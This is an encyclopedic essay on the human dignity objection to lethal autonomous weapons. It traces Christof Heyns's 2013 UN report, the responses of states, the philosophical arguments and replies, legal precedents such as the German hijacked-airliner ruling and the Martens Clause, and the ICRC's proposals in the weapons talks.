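# The human dignity objection to lethal autonomous weapons

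## What the dignity objection claims and where it came from

The human dignity objection to lethal autonomous weapons holds that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if the machine obeys the laws of war and makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Human dignity here means the worth each person has simply as a person, and those who appeal to it usually think it forbids treating anyone as a mere object. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, put the objection before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, and governments have discussed the weapons at the UN ever since. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that the latest talks ended in November 2026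 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

An imagined case isolates what is distinctive about the objection. An autonomous weapon on a front line detects a man, correctly identifies him as an enemy combatant who is neither wounded nor surrendering, and kills him. No civilians are nearby, and over many such attacks the weapon makes mistakes less often than a human crew would.

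Two bodies of law apply to this killing. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. Its rule of distinction allows them to attack combatants and military objects but never to target civilians. Human rights law protects individuals against states in peacetime and, alongside the laws of war, in armed conflict. In peacetime it allows the police to kill only as a last resort, to save another life. The right not to be killed arbitrarily still applies in war, but the laws of war determine what counts as arbitrary, and they allow a soldier to attack an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat. On the ordinary reading of both bodies of law, the killing in the example is lawful.

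Most of the familiar complaints about autonomous weapons therefore don't apply to this case. The weapon did not confuse a civilian with a fighter, it caused no civilian deaths to weigh against a military gain, and it made no mistake for which someone must be held responsible. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer saw this as a problem for campaigners. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019), they pointed out that a case built on distinction suggests that attacking combatants with these weapons is acceptable as long as civilians remain unharmed. Some other worries still apply, such as the fear that robotic war would be so cheap that governments would start more of it, but they concern having the weapons at all and don't show that this particular killing was wrong. According to the dignity objection, the combatant was wronged because no human being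 decided that he should die.

### "Can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) gives the clearest outline of the debate, dividing it into two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can match or beat humans at targeting, judged by results under the laws of war. Heyns thought perfection was the wrong standard, since soldiers often break those laws. He suggested something like a Turing test, in which experts would look at the outcomes of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine had carried out, though he would still have held machines to closer scrutiny than the average soldier. He put legal accountability under the same question. Under human rights law, failing to hold anyone to account for an unlawful killing is itself a violation of the right to life, and jailing or fining a robot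 would serve no useful purpose.

"Should they do it?" asks whether machines ought to have the power of life and death over people even if they turn out to be good at targeting.

Anyone who stops at the first question has what Heyns calls a pragmatic objection. It may be very strong, since a person might believe that software will never reliably recognise a surrender, or that courts will never find a workable way to assign blame. Still, better technology or better law could in principle remove it. A principled objection would stand however well the weapon performed. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because both lead people to demand human control over weapons. But the pragmatic objector wants that control for the sake of accuracy and accountability, and has no reason to insist on it once machines do better alone.

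The dignity objection is a matter of principle, so upholding it could mean that more people die. Heyns accepted that if machines became better than humans at targeting, a ban on full autonomy could lead to deaths that the machines would have prevented, but he still favoured the ban.

### Heyns's 2013 report

Heyns took up the subject as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*, recalled that Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had called in 2010 for urgent consideration of the legal, ethical and moral implications of robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch published its case for a ban in 2012, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April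 2013. Heyns's report went online three days later.

Much of what Heyns (2013) wrote about "lethal autonomous robotics" in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* concerns the first question, which he treated even-handedly. He doubted that the sensors then available were adequate, or that a robot could grasp enough context to recognize that a soldier was surrendering. But in paragraph 69 he conceded that humans "are not necessarily superior to machines in their ability to distinguish". He gave the example of a soldier who meets a stranger who may be a combatant and, afraid for his life, may shoot at once. A robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Heyns also noted that robots do not typically act from revenge or panic, and do not rape. He raised the possibility that, if machines could comply with the laws of war better than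 humans, states might have an obligation to use them.

Heyns raised the question of principle in paragraph 92 and framed it so that these concessions could not answer it. Even if the weapons can comply with the laws of war and on average save lives, he wrote, one must still ask whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". In paragraph 93 he called this "an overriding consideration". If it is inherently wrong, he argued, nothing else can justify deploying the weapons, no matter how competent they are.

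Heyns's "if" formally left the answer open. He was telling the Council how much weight the question carries, but he also leaned heavily to one side. He argued in paragraph 94 that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and, in doing so, take responsibility for each life lost. Delegating that decision would leave a vacuum of moral as well as legal responsibility. He added that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have life-and-death powers over humans. He drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that the law already requires a human decision to kill.

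In paragraph 95 of the report, Heyns borrowed the philosopher Robert Sparrow's comparison that using these weapons on people treats them like "vermin" to exterminate. Heyns himself spoke of "mechanized pesticide". He acknowledged at the start of the paragraph that one may well criticise emotive terms such as "killer robots", but he argued that nobody should ignore the strength of people's intuitive reactions. A strong reaction is some evidence that a practice offends against something people value, but it does not identify the wrong, and it could rest on a mistake.

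The vermin image is also the closest this part of the report comes to mentioning dignity. The word does not appear in the paragraphs on taking human decision-making out of the loop (89 to 97). Heyns did use it when he presented the report, asking for reflection to protect "the value of life and human dignity", according to the press statement reproduced in Scoop's *UN Expert Calls For a Moratorium On Lethal Autonomous Robots*. Three years later, Heyns (2016) referred to living a dignified life and dying a dignified death in the title of his chapter in *Autonomous weapons systems*, and by 2017 he was arguing directly from a right to dignity. In his work, at least, the argument came before its present name. Sharkey (2018) listed Asaro, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen among those who had also tied the case against autonomous weapons to dignity, and listed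 several critics who thought relying on dignity was a mistake.

Heyns's 2013 recommendations were more modest than his language. He asked each state to declare a national moratorium, rather than a ban, on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. Meanwhile, a high-level panel of experts would study the matter and publish its findings within a year. He argued that little may be known about a new weapon's risks before it exists, but that once it does, its availability and the vested interests behind it may defeat any attempt at control. He also placed the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy the weapons. The moratorium fits the "if" in paragraph 93, because one can ask for a pause while a question is open, but a permanent ban on grounds of principle needs an answer to it.

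### How states responded

Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May 2013. According to the official summary by UN Geneva (2013), he hoped that both the disarmament and the human rights communities would take up the issue. He told the Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). About two dozen states then gave their views. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described this as the first debate among governments on these weapons in any multilateral forum.

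Pakistan went furthest. It wanted states to move beyond national moratoria and consider a ban, modelled on the treaty protocol that had outlawed blinding laser weapons. Sierra Leone and Cuba backed the moratorium. The United Kingdom considered existing international law sufficient and had no plans to support a ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, says the UK also rejected a moratorium, but Wareham's transcript of the British statement mentions only a ban. The United States said the issue was not entirely new, because its Aegis and Patriot missile defences had been able to run in an autonomous mode under human supervision for decades.

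No state opposed further discussion, but much of the debate was about where to hold it. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Austria thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place. France and Brazil suggested the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks began the following year.

Only some of the speakers raised the principled question. Morocco was uneasy about giving machines, however intelligent, what would in effect be a right to determine human life. France declared that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire, and that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons that could fire independently. Russia asked what handing a decision from a human being to a machine would mean for human rights doctrine. But most of the concern was about accountability, arms races, drones and easier wars. Even Pakistan, which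 mentioned moral dilemmas, based its call for a ban largely on other grounds: that war without risk to one side is one-sided killing, that it would make the use of force more frequent, and that developing countries would suffer most. The British reply would satisfy someone whose doubts were about compliance with the law, but it gives no reason to think that a lawful killing by a machine is morally acceptable, which is what Heyns had asked.

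### Where the objection stops

The objection covers combatants as well as civilians. This is unusual, because the laws of war give combatants little protection from attack while they are still fighting, and much of the criticism of autonomous weapons has been about civilians. Heyns asked the Council whether people wanted a world in which an algorithm could have them killed "either as combatants or as collateral damage", as Business Recorder's *UN expert demands freeze on robot weapons* reported. He confined his argument to force against human beings, so it does not apply to a naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. It also does not apply to an armed drone whose remote pilot chooses the target and fires.

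Heyns objected to full autonomy, not to every weapon that meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. By full autonomy he meant the absence of meaningful human control, which requires enough human judgement over the use of force for a person to have decided on it and to answer for it. He credited the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, which proposed it as a standard for each individual attack. How much control is enough remains in dispute. Heyns thought it matters a lot how close the human decision is to the attack in space and time, and that the test is whether the weapon is still a tool in human hands. He did not require a human to pull the trigger. He could even foresee control being meaningful where humans only wrote the original program and had a real chance to override the machine. In 2013, however, he had warned that humans often would not have a real chance, since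 robots may reach decisions in nanoseconds.

Heyns illustrated the line with an example in 2017. A high-value enemy commander is inside a building with uninvolved civilians and computers that hold his organisation's plans. Depending on the commander's importance and the number of civilians, the laws of war may permit an attacker to destroy the building with bombs. Now suppose the attacker has a weapon that can enter the building, find the commander and attack only him, sparing the civilians and the computers. Heyns thought this could be a case of meaningful human control, because a human had identified the specific target, and the weapon would operate in a confined space and strike soon after its release. He held that where such control exists and the weapon targets properly, the concerns about life and dignity do not arise, and there may even be an obligation to use it.

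Whether the objection clearly applies to the accurate weapon on the front line depends on whether an officer chose the specific target. If an officer had picked out that particular man and released the weapon a minute earlier, Heyns would probably not have objected. He would have objected if the officer had switched it on a week before with instructions to attack any enemy combatant in the valley, even though the weapon would be equally accurate in both cases. Heyns had once asked for a moratorium, but by 2017 he thought the international discussion had advanced far enough for a firm view, and he argued that states should not allow fully autonomous weapons at all.

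He warned that before a weapon like the one in the building example becomes widely available, one should ask how likely people are to misuse it where human control is less clear. If the danger is serious, it may be necessary to give up the weapon even in the good cases, as with anti-personnel landmines, which someone could conceivably use lawfully on a particular occasion. This argument is pragmatic because it depends on how people would behave, and it could justify banning weapons to which the dignity objection does not apply.

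## Philosophical arguments for the objection and the replies to them

Suppose an autonomous weapon that an officer switched on a week ago finds an enemy soldier and kills him. The laws of war allowed the officer's side to kill this soldier, so a defender of the dignity objection has to explain why the way he was killed was wrong. Lim (2019) noted in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity would beg the question. Defenders have given four main explanations: the weapon treats the soldier as an object, nobody deliberates about his death, he has no chance of mercy, or the killing damages the moral agency of the people on whose behalf it happens.

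### The target as an object

Treating a person as a mere object violates his dignity. An autonomous weapon treats its target as a mere object, because it matches sensor readings to a description and has no conception of what it means to take a life. Killing someone with such a weapon therefore violates his dignity, even when it would be permissible to kill him in some other way.

This argument borrows from Immanuel Kant. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, explained in a 2018 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog that for Kant people have an unconditional worth, beyond any price, because they can recognise moral principles and act on them. Heyns thought that an algorithm reduces its targets to noughts and ones, making each death indistinguishable from any other. Rosert and Sauer wrote in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the victim becomes a "data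 point". In 2013, the robotics engineer Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn accepted that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but thought that programming a robot to kill a human treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". According to *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025), Johnson and Axinn compared the weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

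The same objection applies to existing weapons. An anti-personnel mine kills people much as a mousetrap kills mice, and a shell is equally incapable of regard for the people it hits. Pop asked what sets autonomous weapons apart from long-range missiles, drones and air strikes, and found no satisfactory answer in the literature. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Sharkey agreed that autonomous weapons are against human dignity and supported a ban. But she thought the same of other weapons that cause extreme suffering, such as chemical and nuclear ones, and so advised campaigners not to rely too heavily on dignity. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* (2024) raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could even be an improvement, because imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly without medical care, and a weapon that killed at once might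 spare people that degradation.

A defender of the objection can reply that the gunners, rather than the shell, select the target. This reply implies that mines are objectionable too, which many defenders would readily accept. Artillery is a harder case, because gunners who shell a trench have chosen a place and may know nothing about the men in it. An officer who sends a machine to attack any enemy combatant in a valley has chosen both a place and a description of the people to attack there. It is hard to see why he shows his targets less regard than the gunners show theirs.

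It also seems odd to say that a machine treats anyone as an object, since it has no attitudes towards people. Perhaps the disrespect comes from those who send it. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, illustrated this with a university that has bought a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin. Few people would mind if the university sent in an autonomous robot to exterminate them, but many would recoil if someone did the same to human beings. One explanation is that it expresses contempt for them. This version of the objection doesn't require the machine to have attitudes, but it makes the wrong depend on what a deployment expresses. An army that used the machine because its own crews killed more bystanders would not obviously be expressing contempt for anyone.

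### A death that nobody considered

Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that killing is arbitrary unless a human being has made an informed and considered decision about the life at stake. Autonomous weapons kill without such a decision, so he concluded that their killings are arbitrary however accurate the weapons are. He wanted a treaty to require a human decision in "each and every use of force".

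Asaro based his argument on how law works. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack. Under ICRC guidelines, an act counts as direct participation if it is harmful enough, would cause the harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Judging this requires an understanding of tactics, culture and intentions, and Asaro thought it quite unlike applying the rules of chess. He also compared targeting with justice in court, where due process includes the right to question a rule and to appeal to human understanding. Commanders may delegate authority to a private because a private, unlike a machine, can bear responsibility for using it.

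One can object that the officer did deliberate before he switched the weapon on, and that human soldiers often shoot without deliberating. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, added that a process that reliably reaches the decisions experts in the laws of war would recommend must be sensitive to the right considerations, so he thought it contradictory to call such a process arbitrary.

Asaro admitted that a person who must approve targets in a rush, with poor training or information, may be no better than an automaton. But he denied that this lowers the standard, and he thought it irresponsible to design systems that force people to decide in such conditions. His position is consistent, but a great deal of ordinary combat fails his test. Heyns required deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, though not for every release of force. This weaker standard permits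 artillery, but it also seems to permit an officer to activate an autonomous weapon after deliberating. Heyns replied that anyone who programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance and in the abstract, without full knowledge of the circumstances in which it will fire. This is plausible for an order given a week earlier and much less so for one given a minute earlier. The argument therefore places weapons on a scale, with a missile with a short flight time near the acceptable end and a minefield near the other, but it leaves open where on the scale killing becomes wrong.

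Zając's point depends on what "arbitrary" means. Software that convicted all the guilty and none of the innocent would not give random verdicts, but a defendant could still complain that nobody had judged his case. Asaro needs "arbitrary" to mean something like "not judged by a person". His comparison with courts is weakest here, because a soldier in a sniper's sights, unlike a defendant, has no right to a hearing. If a human attacker owes his target no hearing, it is unclear how much the target loses when a machine takes the attacker's place.

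### The possibility of mercy

Heyns described two thresholds for using force in war. The attack must be lawful, and a human must judge it necessary and warranted in the particular case. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler met a damaged Allied B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it. A machine that attacks every lawful target applies only the first threshold. If people facing death should at least have the possibility that their killer will spare them, such a machine wrongs even lawful targets.

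But a soldier with the discretion to spare lawful targets can also use it to kill people the law protects. Heyns himself called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". Zając pointed out that machines would be incapable of deliberately humiliating people and of most forms of torture. Nobody has shown that soldiers spare lawful targets more often than they murder protected people, and if the argument depended on that comparison, it would be a pragmatic one.

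The best reply is that an army could reduce cruelty without giving up mercy. The law already forbids cruelty to prisoners and civilians, while it permits mercy but does not require it. An army could require a human to approve every attack and let the machine block those it identified as unlawful. Soldiers could then still show mercy, but they would have fewer chances to be cruel. This would work only where there is time for a human to approve each attack.

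Zając concluded that the argument from mercy is the only dignity argument that is valid and doesn't reduce to some other kind of complaint, but that it is too weak to justify a global ban. One reason to agree is that Stigler did more than he was obliged to do. The bomber's crew would have had no grievance under the laws of war if he had fired, so it is odd to say that they had a right to his restraint. A defender of the argument could reply that they had a right only to the chance of restraint, much as a prisoner may have a right to ask for clemency but not to receive it. Heyns conceded, though, that targets in modern warfare often have no real chance to appeal to anybody. He emphasized hope itself, and thought that people lose something when they live in a world where the use of machines has ruled out mercy.

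Programmers could also build in some restraint, such as an instruction not to attack retreating soldiers. Sharkey mentions the philosopher Patrick Lin's suggestion that a machine, having no life of its own to protect, might wound combatants where a soldier would kill them. This restraint would not be mercy in Heyns's sense, because the machine would only be following its instructions, but it could save more people than mercy does. Anyone who still prefers the human soldier must think mercy matters for some reason beyond the lives it saves.

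### The people in whose name the machine kills

Heyns thought that dignity includes being a moral agent, someone who makes moral choices and answers for the results. He argued that when machines make the decisions to kill, the people on whose side they fight lose that role, so the weapons may violate their dignity too. Rosert and Sauer argued that if a society hands killing over to machines, so that no soldier carries the moral burden of having killed, it may lose touch with democratic and humanitarian norms. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), likewise argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who kill as well as those who die. They think official authorisation and routine make this worse by gradually weakening moral restraint.

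These may be good reasons to oppose the weapons, but it is doubtful that they show a wrong to the victim. Suppose two countries use the same machine in the same way, but one debates every killing and mourns the dead while the other forgets them. A soldier killed by the machine dies in the same way whichever country sent it. Keeping the burden of killing on humans also harms the particular soldiers who have to bear it, sometimes for the rest of their lives.

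A defender could argue that a missing conscience wrongs the target because every person is owed a death that weighs on somebody's conscience. Heyns came close to this when he wrote that the value of a life presupposes that someone will internalise the cost of ending it. But this argument closely resembles Asaro's and has the same problem, because the death can weigh on the conscience of the officer who activated the weapon. Without the claim that people are owed such a death, the objection is a prediction about how automated killing changes a society. That prediction needs evidence, and better institutions might prevent the damage, so the objection is pragmatic.

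### Is dignity too vague?

Some critics doubt that the word "dignity" adds anything to these arguments. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, called it "an essentially open concept", which helps even fierce opponents agree on a text. According to Sharkey and Zając, he complained of inflationary uses of the term, such as applying it to the human species rather than to individuals, calling every immoral act a violation of dignity, and using the word to express disgust or end a discussion. Birnbacher tied dignity to a short list of individual rights, including rights against severe humiliation and to a minimum quality of life. He thought that civilians living under the threat of autonomous weapons might suffer dread severe enough to violate such rights, but Sharkey observed that remotely controlled missiles and drones could cause the same dread.

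Birnbacher set combatants aside because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. But many conscripts cannot opt out, and as Zając replied, the laws of war forbid killing even willing soldiers by treachery or in ways that cause needless suffering. Combatants therefore keep some claims about how they are killed, and the dispute is over whether these include a claim to have a human make the decision.

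In a 2016 paper that Sharkey discusses, Saxton argued that war compromises dignity whenever commanders sacrifice people for military objectives, so a weapon's autonomy is not enough to make a killing undignified. He opposed a ban and wanted armies to keep enough control for humans to remain responsible. Pop went further and recommended dropping the word "dignity" until people agree on its meaning. She also considered the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that dignity is a high rank which everyone now shares. On that view, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but she pointed out that death from a virus would then be an insult too. That example need not defeat Waldron's idea, since normally nobody sends the virus, but Pop is right that campaigners seldom argue from rank.

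Rosert and Sauer answered that the laws of war already depend on vague concepts, such as proportionality, unnecessary suffering and the civilian. This comparison only partly answers the objection. Lawyers disagree about when civilian harm is excessive, but they agree that they must weigh it against the expected military advantage. People who invoke dignity disagree about what to look for in the first place. The vagueness weakens the argument about treating people as objects most, because that argument depends on a contested idea of what such treatment is. Asaro's demand for a human decision and Heyns's second threshold are clear enough to discuss without using the word "dignity".

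Rosert and Sauer also answered the retort that "when you are dead, you are dead", whoever or whatever killed you. They replied that who or what does the killing matters to the dying person, because an algorithm denies him recognition as a human being, and even more to the society that kills him. The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering supports them to some extent, since it shows that the manner of a lawful killing can matter. However, a victim can feel that suffering, whereas a man hit by a rocket may never learn whether a person or a computer launched it. Heyns suggested that the harm lies partly in living with the knowledge that one could die in this way. Defenders of the objection can also point out that people can be wronged without ever knowing it, as when a friend secretly betrays them, but this shows only that an unnoticed wrong is possible here.

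### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes that each kill one person, human crews would hit the wrong person 100 times and an autonomous weapon would do so 50 times. Using the weapon would mean 50 fewer people killed by mistake, but all 1,000 would die without a human decision about them. A dignity defender's answer to this case should depend on how the objection is supposed to work.

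If dignity is an absolute bar to using the machine, the army must use the crews even if the machine would make no mistakes, in which case the ban would result in 100 more deaths. Heyns claimed in 2013 that the wrongness of letting machines decide would be an overriding consideration, and the natural reading of this claim is that dignity is an absolute bar.

Suppose instead that dignity is a weighty reason which other reasons can outweigh. The army must then weigh 1,000 affronts to dignity against 50 wrongful deaths, or 20 affronts for every life saved. Someone who thinks a wrongful death is more than 20 times as bad as such an affront should choose the machine. If the machine made 95 mistakes, it would save only five lives, at 200 affronts each, and the same person might well choose the crews. The objection keeps some weight however accurate the weapon becomes, but at some level of accuracy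 the lives saved outweigh it. By 2017 Heyns sometimes wrote this way, calling for a judgement about all the advantages and disadvantages, including what a dignified life requires.

Kahn argued that dignity can be a reason to use an autonomous weapon. In one of his cases, an officer must take a position to prevent large-scale assaults on the basic dignity of non-combatants. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thought the officer had a duty to use the weapon. He reached the same verdict in a further case where the soldiers were well behaved and the weapon was even more accurate. He reasoned that failing to protect non-combatants violates basic dignity, the kind at stake in torture and enslavement, while expressing contempt for combatants more plausibly violates a less urgent kind.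 He gave basic dignity nearly absolute priority, so in the example above he would choose the machine even if it saved only one bystander. Kahn admitted that he had only sketched the distinction, and a defender of the objection will deny that death without a human decision belongs in the lesser category. But he was right that there are claims of dignity on both sides, because the 50 people whom the crews would kill by mistake have dignity too.

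A third possibility is that dignity justifies a general rule. Heyns argued for a new legal norm partly because the effects of autonomous weapons add up over many attacks and many years. Someone who takes this view can admit that the rule leads to 50 more deaths in this campaign and still defend it for its effects across all wars. If the army launched 3,000 strikes because the machine was cheap and put no crews at risk, the machine would kill 150 people by mistake, more than the crews would have killed in 1,000 strikes. The break-even point is 2,000 strikes. This may be the most practical defence of a ban, but it depends mostly on a forecast of how armies will behave.

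Asaro would reject this choice. He argued that if a machine can tell civilians from combatants better than people can, it should advise a human who makes the decision. This could keep most of the gain in accuracy in many settings. The hard cases would be those where waiting for a human decision leads to deaths.

Heyns defended accepting such additional deaths by comparison with torture and mass surveillance. Human rights law forbids torture even where it could save lives, and beyond a certain point respect for privacy rules out surveillance that would make people safer. These examples show that saving lives does not settle every question, but the comparison with torture fails in two ways. Torture is wrong whoever carries it out, whereas a human soldier could lawfully have killed the man in the valley. And a state that refuses to torture a bomber fails to prevent deaths that someone else causes,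 while an army that refuses the more accurate weapon kills the additional 50 people itself. Surveillance is a closer match, because there too the objection is to the means, and a government may pursue the same end in other ways. But Heyns said only that privacy prevails beyond a certain point, which treats it as something to weigh against safety. If dignity works in the same way, the lives saved by a sufficiently accurate machine could outweigh it.

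## Human dignity in law and in the UN weapons talks

If the law gave enemy soldiers a right to dignity that ruled out killing by machine, states would have to respect it whether or not philosophers agreed on the reasons. Some legal systems make dignity an enforceable right. Article 5 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual a right to respect for "the dignity inherent in a human being". Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable, and the Federal Constitutional Court does not let the state weigh it against other interests.

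In most human rights law, however, dignity is mainly the stated reason people have rights. Heyns read the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as recognising a right to dignity, but the Declaration is not a treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty, but its preamble describes dignity as the source of other rights, and its articles mention dignity only for people in detention. The European Convention on Human Rights has no separate right to dignity.

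Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions forbids "outrages upon personal dignity", but it protects only people who take no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Heyns argued that a person who may lawfully be killed still keeps his other rights, including dignity. This is plausible, since even a lawful target has some claims about how he is killed. But neither Article 3 nor a right to dignity specifies who or what must decide to kill him, so Heyns needed a further argument to show that the right to dignity includes a right to a human decision.

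The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which interprets the African Charter, came closest to supplying one. In a 2015 comment on the right to life, it said that the Charter protects a "dignified life". It wanted states to consider new weapons technologies only if they better protect the lives of those affected, and a sufficiently accurate machine could pass that test. But it also called for meaningful human control over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets, and it made no exception for accurate machines. The comment is an authoritative interpretation rather than a treaty, and it covers only African states.

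### Precedents against deciding deaths in advance

Heyns compared autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences, in which a legislature decides in advance, and in general terms, that people convicted of murder will die. In 2000 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, found that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had violated the right to life by imposing such a sentence, because a judge has to consider the particular offender and crime. The US Supreme Court had struck down mandatory death sentences in 1976, objecting that they treated convicts as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

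The comparison has the same strength and weakness as Asaro's comparison with courts. Its strength is that even a guilty convict can complain that nobody considered his case. Its weakness is that the state owes him individual judgement because it holds him in custody and could imprison him instead, whereas in war, as Heyns acknowledged, commanders may target people by category and need not establish that each one poses a threat. A defender of the comparison can return to the argument from mercy and reply that a weapon that attacks everyone who matches its target profile turns the law's permission to kill into a command.

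The other precedent is the German Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 February 2006 on hijacked airliners. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The Court struck the provision down. It held that shooting down the plane to save people on the ground would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects of a rescue operation, violating their dignity and their right to life, even if they would probably have died within minutes anyway.

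The Court's refusal to let the number of lives saved outweigh dignity protected innocent people, so it supports the objection less strongly than it first appears to. The Court held that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the state would be responding to a danger that they had chosen to create and could still end. It struck down the provision even for such planes, but on the separate ground that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose.

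An enemy soldier is not a criminal and may be a conscript, but his opponents attack him because he belongs to the force they are fighting, not as a means of rescuing somebody else. In that respect he is more like the hijackers than the passengers. The German law required a human decision about each plane, and the Court still found a violation, so the absence of human judgement cannot have been the ground of the ruling. The judges worried that the minister would have to decide quickly and with uncertain information about what was happening on board, which fits Heyns's concern about decisions made without full information. But they were considering a peacetime measure. And a rule against killing innocent people to save others does not require an army to accept more bystander deaths so that a human can decide about each combatant.

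### The Martens Clause

No treaty requires a human to make the decision to attack, so some supporters of a ban turn to the Martens Clause. States first adopted it at The Hague in 1899, after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed it. Under its modern form, established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty rule applies. The clause suits the dignity objection because it covers combatants as well as civilians.

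The argument is that autonomous killing is a new practice that no specific rule covers, that the principles of humanity require respect for human dignity, and that letting a machine decide to kill violates that dignity. Campaigners often cite opinion polls as evidence of the public conscience. Some conclude that the weapons are already unlawful, but according to Rosert and Sauer, the usual conclusion is only that states are justified in making new law.

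The modest conclusion is easier to defend, because lawyers disagree about what the clause can do. On a narrow reading, it only reminds states that conduct is not permitted just because no treaty prohibits it, and that customary law still applies. Customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding, and they have not accepted a rule against autonomous killing. On a broader reading, the principles of humanity can make a weapon unlawful by themselves, but then everyone has to agree on what humanity requires, which reopens the dispute about dignity. A government can also deny that there is a legal gap, since the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. Rosert and Sauer thought the argument worth making but feared it would invite this kind of legal dispute. They did not think dignity should have to be put in legal terms before it could count.

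### Why campaigners talked about civilians

In 2014 the talks moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". States met informally at first. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has done most of the work since. The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

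Rosert and Sauer traced the emphasis on civilians to two earlier successful campaigns. Campaigners won a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 by describing them as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from an innocent civilian, and a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 by comparing their unexploded bomblets to landmines. Many of the same organisations then took up autonomous weapons and asked whether these could tell soldiers from civilians. When Human Rights Watch began work on the issue in 2011, it was most interested in whether the weapons were inherently indiscriminate.

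But software, unlike a landmine, might one day recognise civilians. Rosert and Sauer thought this unlikely but not impossible, and noted that opponents of a ban were already using the possibility to draw campaigners into hypothetical debates about technology. They also warned that an argument about civilians could lead to restrictions rather than a ban, because it gives no reason to forbid the weapons where civilians are unlikely to be, such as on the high seas. Meanwhile, dignity kept dropping out of the discussion. The GGE's report of August 2018 stated that "ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work, but none of its ten possible guiding principles mentioned dignity, while five were about law.

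They therefore proposed that campaigners put dignity first and demand human control to preserve it. They wanted campaigners to keep using the other arguments but rely less on distinction. Better sensors would not refute an argument from dignity, and they expected it to gain more public support because people's reactions to the weapons are mostly visceral. It is less clear whether it would persuade governments. A state that wants these weapons can reject a moral claim as easily as a technical one, and a single state can block agreement in the CCW.

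Rosert and Sauer also considered the objection that the CCW deals with the laws of war, where dignity is marginal. They agreed, but argued that the discussion did not have to stay in the CCW. Both earlier bans came from groups of like-minded states that took the issue outside the CCW after it failed to reach agreement. Rosert and Sauer thought this could happen again, and their advice was partly meant to prepare for it.

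### The Red Cross and a ban on targeting people

The ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, brought dignity into the talks in a 2018 paper on ethics. It listed the loss of human dignity as a concern alongside the loss of human agency and moral responsibility. It argued that how people are killed matters as well as whether they are killed, and that this includes how the decision to kill them is made. It found these concerns most acute for weapons designed to target people.

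In May 2021 the ICRC turned this into a recommendation that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, ban those that target people, and limit where, when and against which targets armies can use the rest. It justified the second ban by both ethics and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, so a government could accept that ban without taking a view on dignity. ICRC (2026) renewed the proposal in August, along with a rule limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature.

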